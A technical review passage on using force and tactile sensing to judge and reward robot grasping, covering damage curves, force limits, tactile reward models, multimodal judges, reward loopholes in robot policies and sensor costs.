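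The limit of 300 is also tentative because it comes from one pig, one surgeon and one type of grasper. The microscope measurements were not fully consistent, and a judge trained on such labels would reproduce their errors. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, repeated measurements scored about 0.8 for grasped tissue but only 0.3 to 0.5 for untouched tissue, where muscle thickness varies naturally.

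In *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?*, Tatanis, Natsos and colleagues (2023) clamped a surgical robot's grasper and three hand-held ones onto a pig's bowel at maximum force for five minutes each. Histology showed inflammation but no dead tissue, and they concluded that surgeons could use the robotic grasper safely at any pressure it can apply. They did not measure the force. If the robotic grasper had held the bowel with 20 newtons, the top of its design range, the force–time product would have been 6,000 newton-seconds, 20 times the limit that Barrie and colleagues suggest.

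The two findings can both be true, because Barrie's team looked for any change in the muscle layers and Tatanis's team looked for irreversible damage. But the evidence for safety is weak. Tatanis and colleagues also used a single pig, had no untouched tissue for comparison and did not study how the injuries developed later. They cite an earlier study that found no connection between the duration of a grasp and the damage. If that holds in general, force multiplied by time is the wrong measure of risk.

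An injury can become easier or harder to detect in the hours after a grasp. According to Barrie and colleagues, inflammatory cells can take up to 24 hours to gather in noticeable numbers, so an examination right after the grasp may miss them. In an earlier experiment they describe, bowel left in the animal for four hours after grasping showed no damage to the naked eye, possibly because the dents had recovered.

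### From exposure to damage

Force and tactile sensors measure the load an object has received, but damage also depends on how much load the object can withstand. Beveridge and Nayar reduced excess grip force in successful grasps by more than half compared with methods that do not adapt to the object. The fruit received less load, but the force readings alone do not show how many bruises this prevented. Surgical training has the same problem. *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments* scores trainees by peak force and impulse, but notes that nobody has validated safe limits for either in living tissue.

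To turn exposure into a verdict, an engineer needs a damage curve, which gives the share of objects harmed at each level of exposure. Obtaining one usually means destroying objects. For example, the engineer could squeeze 20 peaches at each of four forces, wait a day and cut them open:

| Grip force | Bruised peaches out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 5 N | 0 |
| 10 N | 2 |
| 15 N | 9 |
| 20 N | 17 |

With these peaches, a limit of 10 newtons would still allow grips that bruise about one peach in ten. A single breaking force does not show this spread. *ANGEL* measured the force that visibly damaged tomatoes and used the average as the threshold. If the values are spread evenly around the average, about half of the tomatoes would show damage below it. The average is therefore useful only for assessing a gripper whose force stays far below it.

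*Susceptibility of Impact Damage to Whole Apples* describes damage by its size instead. The researchers waited 24 hours after drop tests for bruises to develop, then cut the apples open and divided each bruise's volume by the energy of the impact. If 0.4 joules caused a bruise of 400 cubic millimetres, the ratio would be 1,000 cubic millimetres per joule, and an engineer could expect about 100 cubic millimetres from 0.1 joules. This estimate assumes that damage is proportional to energy, so even the slightest impact would cause some damage. Only tests at low energies can show whether some impacts are harmless.

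A damage curve also applies only to objects like those in the test. Fruit softens as it ripens, and *Next-Generation Harvester Technologies* cites a study in which ripening accounted for most of the loss of stiffness in kiwifruit. Variety matters too. In one study of mechanical harvesting cited by *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods*, the share of undamaged apples ranged from 53% to 72% across five varieties.

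The contact area can matter as much as the force. *Learning-Based Slip Detection for Robotic Fruit Grasping and Manipulation under Leaf Interference* describes a gripper that tightens when an apple slips. To avoid damage, its developers kept the contact pressure below 0.31 newtons per square millimetre, a published limit for Fuji apples. The force at that pressure is 31 newtons if spread evenly over 100 square millimetres, but only 6.2 newtons over 20 square millimetres. Under a rounded contact, the pressure is uneven. In the standard elastic model, the pressure at the centre is 1.5 times the average, which lowers the permissible force over 100 square millimetres to about 21 newtons. A tactile sensor that maps the contact can measure the area needed for this calculation.

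Bending a circuit board can crack solder joints and components out of a camera's view. Electronics manufacturers therefore glue strain gauges to sample boards and measure strain, which is how much the surface stretches, during assembly. The industry guideline IPC/JEDEC-9704 describes the method. A robot pressing a connector into a board hardly bends it if a support sits directly underneath, but the same push bends it much more if the nearest supports are several centimetres away. A force limit from one fixture may therefore be wrong for another, while a strain limit accounts for the difference.

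When a robot regrasps an object several times, each grasp may look harmless on its own, and an engineer cannot predict the total damage from the damage rate of a single grasp. Suppose one squeeze bruises 5% of peaches. If every squeeze carried an independent 5% risk, ten squeezes would bruise about 40%. If the 5% were just the weakest peaches, nine more squeezes of the same strength would bruise no others. If small injuries add up, the share could exceed 40%. The engineer can find out which case is closest to the truth only by squeezing peaches repeatedly and cutting them open.

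### Learning from later inspection

An engineer can also build a damage curve from a robot's ordinary work by inspecting the objects later and matching each result to the recording of that attempt. The results then serve as labels for setting up a judge that evaluates attempts immediately.

Suppose a robot moves 100 peaches while tactile sensors record the highest grip force on each. A day later, someone cuts all of them open and finds 20 bruised. The engineer checks how two force limits would have performed:

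| Force limit | Bruised and flagged | Bruised but missed | Sound but flagged | Sound and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 N | 18 | 2 | 24 | 56 |
| 12 N | 12 | 8 | 4 | 76 |

With a limit of 8 newtons, the judge misses 10% of the bruised peaches and raises a false alarm for 30% of the sound ones. At 12 newtons, it misses 40% and raises a false alarm for 5%. For 20 bruised and 80 sound peaches, that makes 26 errors at the lower limit and 12 at the higher one. The higher limit is better if both kinds of error are equally serious, but the lower limit is better if a missed bruise is more than about 3.3 times as serious as a false alarm.

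These rates are uncertain because they rest on only 20 bruised peaches. Two misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 30%. The engineer should also test the chosen limit on new peaches, because a limit chosen for how well it worked on one batch tends to do worse on others.

The engineer can use the same labels to find which measurement best predicts damage. They could compare peak force, average pressure, the force–time product and the energy lost between closing and opening, and keep whichever most clearly separates bruised peaches from sound ones. If none separates them well, the sensors are probably not recording what causes the bruises.

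Some peaches may have been bruised before the robot touched them. *Early Apple Bruise Detection via Discrete Hyperspectral Signatures with SHAP-Guided Feature Selection* acknowledges that visually inspecting apples before an experiment cannot rule out early damage under the skin. Peaches from the same delivery that the robot never handled provide a baseline. If 5% of them are bruised, the robot probably did not cause about five of the 20 bruises in the example. Some of these five would be in gently grasped peaches and count as misses, although no force limit could have caught them.

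Cutting open every peach would leave none to sell, so in regular operation the engineer can cut open only a sample. The sample must include peaches that the judge passed, because inspecting only the flagged ones would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses. If the judge passes 900 of 1,000 peaches, and 3 of 100 chosen at random from those 900 are bruised, it has probably missed about 27 in total. An infrared camera could label many more peaches without destroying them, if the engineer first checks its results against some that have been cut open.

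Random inspection also shows when a force limit has become outdated. If next week's peaches are riper, more of the peaches that pass will turn out to be bruised, and the engineer can lower the limit. The inspection results take at least a day, and the judge will keep passing damaged fruit until they arrive.

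## Using force and touch in rewards and verdicts

An engineer who has a force limit or a damage curve still has to decide how it should change a verdict based on video. The engineer can write a fixed rule that overrules the camera, add a learned reward for contact to a visual reward, or give one model both the video and the contact data. Each method tends to go wrong in its own way:

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
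|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Visual verdict and measured force | Success only if the video looks right and the force stays within its limit | The limit is wrong, or the load bypasses the sensor |
| Added reward | Touch readings for one score, images for another | A weighted sum at every moment | A high score on one part makes up for a low score on the other |
| Joint model | Instruction, video and contact data | A verdict, a score or an explanation | The model ignores or misreads the contact data |

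### A force limit that overrules the camera

Under a fixed rule, an attempt passes if the camera-based judge reports success and the force stays below a limit. Because the force check can only turn successes into failures, it removes some false successes but cannot correct the verdict on an attempt that the judge wrongly failed.

Suppose a robot makes 200 attempts at a task. It completes the task gently in 100 of them and with too much force in 40, and it fails in 60. A camera-based judge passes 90% of the completed attempts, gentle or rough, and half of the failed ones. Of these 156 passes, 66 (42%) are wrong. A force rule then rejects 75% of the rough attempts and, because of measurement errors, 10% of all the others. Of the 117 attempts that still pass, 36 (31%) are wrong. Most of these errors (27) are failed attempts, which a limit on peak force is not meant to detect. The rule also rejects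 nine gentle successes.

The same kind of rule can be part of a reward. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTacTune*, trained a robot to use touch to correct the movements of a camera-based policy. At each moment, the robot received

reward = rescaled (approach + grasp + object movement) − safety penalty.

The approach and object movement terms came from the camera, and the grasp term and safety penalty came from a gel sensor on the gripper. The grasp term was 1 if the average depth of the dent in the gel exceeded a threshold. If the average displacement of the gel's markers exceeded another threshold, the robot received a large negative reward and had to start again. A human operator added a reward of 1 for each completed task.

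Between the two thresholds, the grasp and safety terms do not change with grip force, so a 4-newton and a 30-newton grip would score the same on both if they fell within this range. Whether the safety penalty responds to a squeeze at all depends on how the program averages the displacements. Averaging them as vectors largely cancels out the spreading that a squeeze causes, but averaging their lengths does not.

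After 40 to 80 minutes of practice, success rates on the four tasks rose from 5–40% to 85–100%. The policy also received touch as an input, so the gain does not show how much the reward contributed. Success rates also do not measure how gently the robot completed the tasks.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) offers more direct evidence that a contact term in the reward can change behaviour. A simulated robot had to push an object to a target on a very slippery table, with a friction coefficient of 0.03. Some policies trained without force or touch sensing shoved the object so hard that it slid or rolled to the target. Adding a tactile reward greatly reduced this behaviour.

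Penalties also differ in which kinds of contact they discourage. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) penalised impacts at the fingertips of a robot hand, measured as the increase in force from one moment to the next. A steady 30-newton grip adds nothing to this measure, so the measure suits collisions better than long squeezes. Most of the approaches tested had trouble learning gentle behaviour even in a simple environment, probably in part because a robot can avoid every impact by never touching the object. Some versions also rewarded the robot for outcomes it had not predicted, which encourages it to explore.

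### A reward learned from touch

To write a rule, an engineer has to know in advance which contact is good. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TaRL*, instead trained a reward model on touch recordings of successful and failed attempts. The model estimates how much of the task the robot has completed:

1. A sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers produces a deformation map, which shows how far each point on its surface has moved in three directions.
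2. The program selects 16 evenly spaced moments from the attempt so far.
3. It divides all the maps from these moments by the largest displacement in any of them.
4. A neural network turns the sequence into a number between 0 and 1.

The training data contain three kinds of sequence. T is the length of the whole attempt:

| Training sequence | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A successful attempt up to step t | t ÷ T |
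| A successful attempt played forward to step i, then backward for t steps | (i − t) ÷ T |
| A failed attempt | 0 at every step |

In an attempt with 100 steps, the correct progress value at step 50 is 0.5. If the recording runs forward to step 60 and then back by 20 steps, the correct value is 0.4. These reversed sequences teach the network that a robot can lose progress, for example when an object slips out of its grip. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and correct values.

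A drawback of labeling failed attempts 0 throughout is that a good grasp also gets a 0 if the robot later fails to thread the nut. The same grasp could be labeled 0.3 in a successful recording, so the network learns a value in between.

To train a policy, Wu and colleagues combined three rewards:

total reward = task reward + α × tactile reward + β × visual reward.

In simulation, the task reward covered reaching, lifting, moving and placing the object but not the stability of the grasp. The visual reward came from ReWiND, which has the same design and estimates progress from images. The weights α and β set how much the learned rewards count.

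For each of four simulated tasks, Wu and colleagues trained the reward model on 200 successful and 800 failed attempts with the object in one position. They then trained policies with the object in other positions. In a comparison without the visual reward, the tactile reward raised the success rate on threading a nut from 34% to 56%, averaged over three training runs. In a separate test on three tasks, adding both learned rewards sped up training further and substantially raised success on peg insertion.

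The visual reward depended more on the object's position than the tactile reward did. In familiar positions, the visual reward's average score was about 0.5 higher for successful attempts than for failed ones. In new positions, the gap shrank to 0.1, even though the researchers had trained this version on several positions. The tactile reward still separated successes from failures in new positions, because a grasp produces similar readings wherever the object lies.

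The two rewards also differed over the course of an attempt. In one successful gear assembly, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off once the gripper reached the object, while the tactile reward kept rising until the gear was in place. One would expect this if the camera shows the approach better than the contact, but it is a single recording.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple rule that rewarded the robot whenever a touch-based detector registered a grasp. The robot took longer to learn to thread the nut with this rule than with the learned reward. Once the robot holds the nut, the rule gives the same reward whether or not the nut is turning onto the thread.

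For the tests on a real arm, the researchers trained the reward model on 40 successful and 40 failed attempts per task. They trained the policies on 180 other recordings, which a person had labelled as successes or failures. Adding the tactile reward to these labels raised the success rate for picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. The rate rose by 45 percentage points for picking up a peg and by 10 for inserting it.

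### Why the tactile reward may not discourage a hard grip

These results show that touch can help a robot learn to complete a task. Wu and colleagues did not report grip forces, and their reward model's design makes it poorly suited to penalising excessive grip force.

The main technical obstacle is that the program divides each sequence by its own maximum. Suppose that the sensor's deformation is proportional to force and equally strong in every direction. The light and heavy grips on the 0.3-kilogram cup then look like this:

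| Force on one finger | Light grip | Heavy grip | Light grip after division | Heavy grip after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal force, fingers half closed | 2 N | 15 N | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Normal force, fingers closed | 4 N | 30 N | 1 | 1 |
| Normal force during the lift | 4 N | 30 N | 1 | 1 |
| Shear force during the lift | 1.5 N | 1.5 N | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Before the lift, the division removes the difference between the two grips. During the lift, some of the difference remains in the shear, because the cup's weight is the same in both cases. The size of the contact patch may also help tell the grips apart. In the standard elastic model of a rounded object, contact area grows with force to the power of two thirds, so the patch would be nearly four times as large under the 30-newton grip as under the lighter one. But if a flat object covers the whole pad, the contact area does not change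 with force.

The network could therefore learn to recognise some hard grips, but it is not trained to score them lower. In a successful attempt, the correct score at the halfway point is 0.5 whether the robot squeezes with 4 newtons or 30. If light grips slip more often and appear mainly in failed attempts, the network may even learn to score hard grips higher.

The division makes the reward model easier to reuse on other objects. A model that Wu and colleagues trained on placing a box also helped a robot learn to place a can. An engineer who wants to preserve absolute force could instead divide by one fixed value for each sensor. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of fixed scaling in *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* when training a model to encode movement and touch together.

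A touch sensor alone does not make a reward favour gentle handling. The engineer would also have to either label attempts as 0 when later inspection linked them to a bruise, or subtract a separate penalty when the original force readings exceed a limit.

Even a perfect score for gentleness can have too little weight when it is added to a score for success. In the earlier example, one cup in ten is damp, so a light grip succeeds in 90% of attempts and a heavy grip in all of them. If each success earns 1 point and each gentle success earns an additional α, the light grip averages 0.9 × (1 + α) and the heavy grip averages 1, so the light grip scores higher only if α is greater than about 0.11. If three cups in ten were damp, α would have to exceed about 0.43. A fixed rule that gives every heavy grip 0 avoids this problem, but a grip just above the force limit then earns the same reward as one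 far above it.

### Models that read video and contact data together

A joint model could weigh video and force differently in each attempt. It could rely on video to check that the robot picked up the right plug and on force to check that the plug is fully in. An engineer first has to choose how to represent the force data for the model.

Experiments with policies give some guidance. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, describing the forces in text helped more than adding tactile images to the camera view. With both, it succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 50% for the text alone, and used more tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes. With tactile data but no camera images, it succeeded in only 16%. *VisForce* instead drew the current and desired forces onto the images, next to the corresponding fingertips,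 which could help a judge see where each force acts.

A model may also need an example of the finished task. Tanaka notes that the model inserting pegs in *TacZero* received its goal only in text, so it had no picture of a fully inserted peg to compare with its camera view. An engineer could give a judge both a picture and the force trace of a known success.

Some models use touch to assess a robot's work in words. *Tactile-VLA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy that stops at regular intervals to answer whether it has completed the task. If the answer is no, it infers the cause from its sensor data and writes a new instruction. While wiping a board, for example, it might output that its grip on the eraser is firm enough but it is pressing too lightly on the board.

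Huang and colleagues trained this ability on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to wipe a whiteboard, with written explanations for the failures. They tested the policy on a blackboard, where chalk needs more pressure. In their example, wiping with 3.5 newtons failed, so the policy increased the force to 6.7 newtons and removed the chalk. The policy succeeded in 80% of attempts on the blackboard, while a version with touch but without the written reasoning succeeded in 15%. On the whiteboard, the two versions succeeded in 75% and 80% of attempts, respectively.

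These figures measure how often the robot cleaned the board, not how often its verdicts were correct. A policy that always concluded "failed, press harder" might also do well on the blackboard. Huang and colleagues did not test the written reasoning without touch, so it is unclear whether the robot's policy recognised failure from the force or from the chalk it could still see on the board.

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing verdicts, although their reward model does not use language. On average, it gave much higher scores to 50 successful attempts than to 150 failed ones, all held out of training. Wu and colleagues did not turn these scores into verdicts and count the errors.

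Tests of language-based judges, such as the one by Navasardyan and colleagues, have mostly relied on cameras. Chen's camera-based RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by one model of robot arm. Images are evidently enough for many tasks, so a useful test of a judge that uses touch would have to include attempts that look alike on video but differ in force or outcome.

### Why a model may ignore touch

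A model that receives force data may still base its output almost entirely on images. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining camera images with torques from a robot arm's joints. In one task, the robot had to put an empty water bottle on one plate and a full bottle on another. The bottles looked the same, so the robot had to use the torques to tell them apart. The other tasks were opening the lid of an egg boiler and pulling out a twist-lock connector.

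| Policy | Empty bottle | Full bottle | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 50 |
| Images and torques, simply joined | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 15 of 50 |
| Torques passed on only during contact | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 34 of 50 |
| The same, with a learned weight for torque | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 41 of 50 |

The policy without torques tended to treat every bottle as empty. Adding torques alone did not improve the total. Lei and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the torque readings, which also fluctuate while the arm moves freely and can disturb movements that the policy would otherwise plan well from images. Blocking the torques until the robot touched something helped far more than any other single change.

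Another version showed the neglect of torque more clearly. It combined the outputs of an image network and a torque network using learned weights. The image network's average weight was 0.76 without contact and 0.77 during contact, so the model did not rely more on torque when torque became informative, even though the researchers had blocked the noisy torque readings from free movement.

In *VT-WAM*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain how training can cause this imbalance. Images are informative at nearly every moment, while touch is informative only during brief contact. Suppose that contact matters in 5% of the moments in a recording. Using touch well might reduce the prediction error in those moments by 20%, which lowers the total error by about 1% if errors are equally large throughout. Using images slightly better might reduce the error by 2% at every moment. Improving the use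 of images then lowers the total error more, although those few moments of contact may decide whether the robot succeeds.

The researchers compared six policies on real tasks. On wiping a board, wiping a vase and peeling a cucumber, OmniVTLA, a VLA with tactile input, scored 33% on average, while π0.5, which has no tactile input, scored 37%. On three insertion tasks, OmniVTLA scored 38% and π0.5 scored 28%. With 60 attempts per policy in each group, both differences could be due to chance, and the policies differ in more than touch, so the results do not show that adding tactile input reliably helps.

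Tian and colleagues' own policy, VT-WAM, learns to predict how touch will change as well as what the camera will show. During contact, its training adds a penalty if the policy gives more weight to images than to touch:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (share of attention on images − share of attention on touch).

The penalty raised the score from 70% to 85% on wiping the vase and from 50% to 55% on inserting a tube, with 20 attempts each. In one trial, the researchers lowered the vase while the robot was wiping it, which barely changed the image from the wrist camera. The policy trained without the penalty kept relying on images and did not respond to the loss of contact, while the one trained with it found the surface again and finished the task.

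Tian and colleagues also tested a version given only the first moment of the touch sequence. It scored 40% on the vase and 30% on the tube, compared with 70% and 50% for a version given the full sequence. A judge would probably also benefit from a recording of contact over time rather than a single reading.

All of these models are policies, which learn from many movements within each attempt. A judge often learns from only one verdict per attempt, and force rarely changes that verdict, so few training examples teach the judge to use force. If force changes the verdict in 3 of 100 training attempts, a judge that ignores force can still agree with 97% of the labels. If people gave those labels after watching only video, agreement could reach 100%.

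An engineer can test whether a judge neglects force data by giving it the same video twice, once with the force trace from the 4-newton grip and once with the trace from the 30-newton grip. The instruction should state that the cup is fragile and give a force limit between the two. If the verdict stays the same, the judge is not using the force data correctly.

### Training a policy against a contact signal

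Once a contact signal becomes part of a reward, a policy can learn to satisfy the measurement without handling the object gently. Some evidence shows that success and force can change in different directions. Zheng and colleagues first trained a policy to peel cucumbers from human demonstrations, then tried several ways to improve it. They measured force by how much the gel on the fingertips deformed, mainly sideways, and compared it with the experts' recordings:

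| Further training | Success in 20 attempts | Average deviation from the experts' force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 2.04 |
| Reward for grasp intensity | 70% | 1.78 |
| Reward based on tactile safety | 70% | 1.69 |
| Reward for resembling experts, without correcting failures | 80% | 2.89 |
| Reward for resembling experts, with corrections | 85% | 0.51 |

Without corrections, rewarding the policy for resembling the experts' movement and touch added one successful attempt, while the force moved further from theirs. This does not prove that the policy exploited the reward. The force may have been too low or too high, and the measurement gives little information about how hard the gripper squeezed. The reward was also based on the policy's predicted movement and touch, which may have differed from what then happened. With corrections based on expert examples, Zheng and colleagues improved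 both success and force.

Two other ways of exploiting a contact signal are plausible, but none of the training experiments described here reports either. One is to keep the force just below a peak limit. Suppose the limit for the 0.3-kilogram cup is 25 newtons. A 5-newton grip holds the cup only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.29, while a 24-newton grip needs only 0.06. If friction varies and the reward does not penalize forces below the limit, it gives the policy an incentive to squeeze with nearly 25 newtons. It also gives no incentive to let go early, so a force limit meant for brief contact could allow a long, hard squeeze.

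A small penalty for every newton would discourage unnecessary force even below the limit. In *TAC-LOCO*, a penalty on unnecessary force roughly halved the average contact force without changing the success rate. The engineer can also limit how long the squeeze lasts and how much pressure it produces. Each added measure closes one loophole, but the limits must still let the robot do the task.

The policy might also learn to press with surfaces that have no sensor, such as the bare edges of its fingers. A reward that depends on contact with the pads can discourage this. *TMA* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to open doors with the reward

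reward = reaching + grip × (turning the knob + opening the door) − penalty for abrupt or large movements.

The grip term depends on whether opposing fingertips touch the knob within the areas their sensors cover. It is meant to provide touch data that help the robot adapt, but it also reduces the reward for turning the knob with a part of the hand that the sensors don't cover. The robot could still touch the knob with its fingertips while pressing harder with another part of the hand. The knob and door terms reward turning only when it goes further than before in the same attempt, so the robot cannot gain more reward by rocking the knob back and forth.

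Comparing several sensors can reveal such a hidden load. When the gripper holds the cup still in the air, the shear forces on the finger pads should add up to the cup's weight of 2.9 newtons. If they add up to only 1 newton, something outside the pads is carrying the other 1.9. The gripper's motor current provides a rougher check. If it indicates a much harder squeeze than the pads measure, some of the force may be acting on the edges of the fingers.

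It also helps to keep one measurement out of training. An engineer could train with the finger pads but evaluate the policy with a force-sensing object whose readings never enter the reward or the policy's input. If the force measured by the pads falls during training but the force measured by the object does not, the policy has probably learned to avoid the pads rather than to grip gently. The withheld sensor has to cover places that the training sensor misses, because a second pad in the same position would miss the same contacts.

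How a policy learns also affects how easily it can find such loopholes. Wu's team trained its real robot on a fixed set of recordings, so the policy could not try new ways to raise the tactile reward during training. Yu's robot practised on the real tasks, so it could adjust its behaviour to the reward. High success rates after training on fixed recordings are therefore little evidence that a policy would not find loopholes in the reward during long practice.

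A withheld sensor also loses some of its value if the engineer uses it repeatedly to choose among policies. Of 50 trained policies, the one with the lowest force reading may be the gentlest, or it may apply force where the sensor is least able to detect it. The engineer should check the chosen policy with another measurement, such as a later inspection of the objects it handled.

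## What force and touch sensing costs, and when it can be used sparingly

Many robots can't measure force. *TinyARM-X* (2026) gives the example of the SO-101, an arm that costs less than $200 and accepts only position commands. Arms that control torque are still expensive, so a laboratory with the cheapest arms can't estimate force from joint torques and has to buy or build a sensor.

### Purchase prices

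A commercial wrist sensor adds noticeably to the price of an arm. In September 2026, RobotShop listed one for $2,970, including US tariffs (*UFACTORY 6-Axis Force Torque Sensor for xArm & 850 (400N)*). A matching arm starts at $10,499 (Silicon Valley Robotics Center's *UFACTORY xArm 6*), so the sensor adds about 28%. Other prices are harder to find. The reseller Knoxlabs gives prices on request for a wrist sensor (*Robotiq FT 300-S Force Torque Sensor*) and magnetic fingertips (*XELA Robotics uSkin uSPr 2F*). A two-finger gripper needs two of the fingertips.

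The GelSight Mini, an optical fingertip sensor, launched in September 2022 at $499 per sensor, according to Halfacree's *Plug-and-Play GelSight Mini Brings "Superhuman" AI-Powered Tactile Sensing Capabilities to All*. The price may have changed since then. *Design and Benchmarking of A Multi-Modality Sensor for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) puts the cost of a self-built optical fingertip at about $50, including the camera and 3D printing.

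Research groups have also built six-axis sensors from cheap parts. *Delta6* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far springs turn under load. *ShapeForce* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the robot's wrist camera to film how a soft plastic wrist deforms. *CoinFT* (Choi, Low and colleagues, 2025) puts rubber pillars between two circuit boards and measures the capacitance, which changes as the boards move.

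| Device | Price | Range | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFACTORY wrist sensor | $2,970 | 400 N | RobotShop |
| MinebeaMitsumi miniature sensor | $1,200 or more | 40 N | Choi and colleagues |
| GelSight Mini, one finger | $499 in 2022 | Depends on gel and calibration | Halfacree |
| Delta6 | $583, including a $249 computer | 25 N | Feng and colleagues |
| CoinFT | $10.93 in materials | 15 N normal, 5 N shear | Choi and colleagues |
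| ShapeForce | About $6 in materials | Not rated in newtons | Zhu and colleagues |

The cheap designs have small ranges. A CoinFT under each finger could measure the 4-newton grip on the cup, but for the 30-newton grip it could only show that the force had exceeded 15 newtons. ShapeForce outputs deformation instead of newtons. Its signal follows the true force closely, so an engineer could convert it to newtons after comparing it once with a borrowed calibrated sensor.

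The cheap ShapeForce wrist worked about as well for controlling a robot as an expensive commercial sensor from UFACTORY. Zhu and colleagues compared the two on six tasks, with 20 attempts each. The robot succeeded every time on four of the tasks with either sensor. It inserted a USB plug in 90% of attempts with ShapeForce and 100% with the UFACTORY sensor, and assembled a toy desk in 80% with ShapeForce and 65% with the UFACTORY sensor. People judged these outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show how well either sensor's readings could be used to judge success.

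### Mounting, calibration and wear

A wrist sensor reduces the weight an arm can lift. The xArm 6 is rated for 5 kilograms, so a sensor and adapter weighing half a kilogram would take a tenth of that. A soft wrist such as ShapeForce also sags. With 0.8 kilograms attached, it shifted by 3.3 millimetres when turned sideways, which matters if a plug has to be positioned to within a millimetre.

Size is the bigger problem on a finger. CoinFT is 2 millimetres thick, but two camera-based sensors in Choi and colleagues' comparison measure 43 and 51 millimetres along their longest side. A gripper with fingertips that large may not fit between closely packed objects.

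Even an expensive sensor needs checking. UFACTORY specifies a resolution of 0.1 newtons for sideways forces on one version of its wrist sensor. That is the smallest change the sensor can register, and it does little to show whether the reading is correct. RobotShop lists crosstalk of 3% of full range for the same specification, or 4.5 newtons on the 150-newton sideways axes. An engineer can check for such errors by hanging a known weight from the gripper in several orientations.

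Calibration makes cheap sensors considerably more accurate. Feng and colleagues found that uncalibrated Delta6 sensors had errors of up to 7% of full range on each axis, excluding the worst 1% of readings. A neural network trained on reference measurements reduced this to 3.8%. Some cheaper designs need more upkeep. Feng and colleagues describe a fibre-optic sensor, with about $30 of parts, that needs precise alignment during assembly and regular recalibration.

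Optical fingertips need a new no-contact reference image whenever the sensor or gel changes. *GelSight Mini · gel & wear variation*, a self-published study that relies partly on unreleased data, tested force prediction on a new sensor with a different gel. Predictions scored 0.90 with a reference image estimated from the new sensor's own recordings, but 0.40 with the old sensor's image. The score appears to be a rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions put the forces in the right order. A new reference image may therefore be enough for comparing attempts, though not for applying a limit in newtons.

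The same study found no detectable wear after about 25 hours of gripping. The image did shift during an 88-hour break, which the study attributes to remounting the sensor. At the launch price of $49 per gel, a pair costs $98. If it lasts 25 hours and each attempt takes 30 seconds, it covers 3,000 attempts at about 3 cents each. If a sharp edge cuts the gels after 100 attempts, the cost rises to almost a dollar per attempt. Halfacree noted that the company had not said how often users would need to replace the gels. In a later press release, GelSight (2025) claimed that a new gel was up to 40% more durable in the company's own tests.

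Choi's and Zhu's teams both describe commercial six-axis sensors as easily damaged. According to UFACTORY's manual, a repair usually takes one to two weeks plus shipping. A laboratory with only one sensor has to stop measuring force during that time or buy a spare.

ShapeForce is cheap to replace, but its plastic softens with use. After 10,000 loadings, a learned policy's success at assembling the toy desk fell from 80% to 60%, and five new demonstrations brought it back to 80%. New demonstrations would not correct a judge that uses a fixed limit on deformation. The same force bends softer plastic further, so the judge would start to fail gentler attempts.

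### Data and engineering time

Wrist force data take almost no storage. In *FAWAM*, He, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded six force and torque values 120 times per second, alongside three cameras at 30 frames per second. At four bytes per value, the force data for a 30-second attempt take up 86 kilobytes, while the uncompressed video takes about 2.5 gigabytes. Even if the video is compressed a hundredfold, the force data add only 0.35%. Optical fingertip sensors need much more storage because they produce video. Two of them with the same resolution and frame rate as the cameras would increase the video data by two thirds.

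There is therefore little reason to store only a smoothed force signal. He et al. filtered out fluctuations faster than about 10 per second. This may suit a policy, but it would hide most of a short impact from a judge.

The largest cost may be labor. Someone has to mount the sensor, route its cable, match its clock to the cameras, subtract the gripper's weight and check the result. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, 30 hours cost as much as the UFACTORY sensor, which comes with software for the company's arms. CoinFT's $11 covers only materials, and building one takes a laser cutter, a vacuum to remove air bubbles from the rubber, and careful alignment. CoinFT could easily end up costing more than the UFACTORY sensor for a single robot, but it may cost less for 20 because the engineer has to work out the process only once.

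A team that already uses force to control its robots has already covered most of these costs. On four tasks, He and colleagues' full policy succeeded in 85% of 80 attempts, while a camera-only version trained with equally many human corrections succeeded in 54%. The sensor was worth having for the policy alone, and the same recordings could be given to a judge at little extra cost.

### Recordings without force

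Buying a sensor cannot add force measurements to a video already recorded without them. Repeating the attempts with a sensor would produce new forces, which may differ from the original ones. Most robot video and nearly all video of people has no synchronised force data. He and colleagues say they left force out of the part of their model that predicts video because of the lack of large datasets that include both. They added it only to the part that predicts the robot's movements, which they could train on 90 demonstrations per task.

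Existing force data are also hard to combine. In *Learning Physical Interaction*, Shan, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 53 robot learning methods that use force or touch. The methods' data come from wrist sensors, joint torques, motor currents, gel images, pressure pads and robot skins, which do not all measure the same quantity or share a unit. Even sensors of the same model can differ. In the GelSight study, switching to another type of gel changed the image more than switching to another sensor did. A dataset from many laboratories would need shared calibration tests, such as pressing every sensor with the same set of weights.

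Force can be made an optional input. *Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Sereact for warehouse robots that uses force feedback only if the robot supports it, so the same model can run on robots with different sensors. For robots that lift objects by suction, the researchers suggest using vacuum pressure, which the robot may already measure, as a sign of whether the hold is secure.

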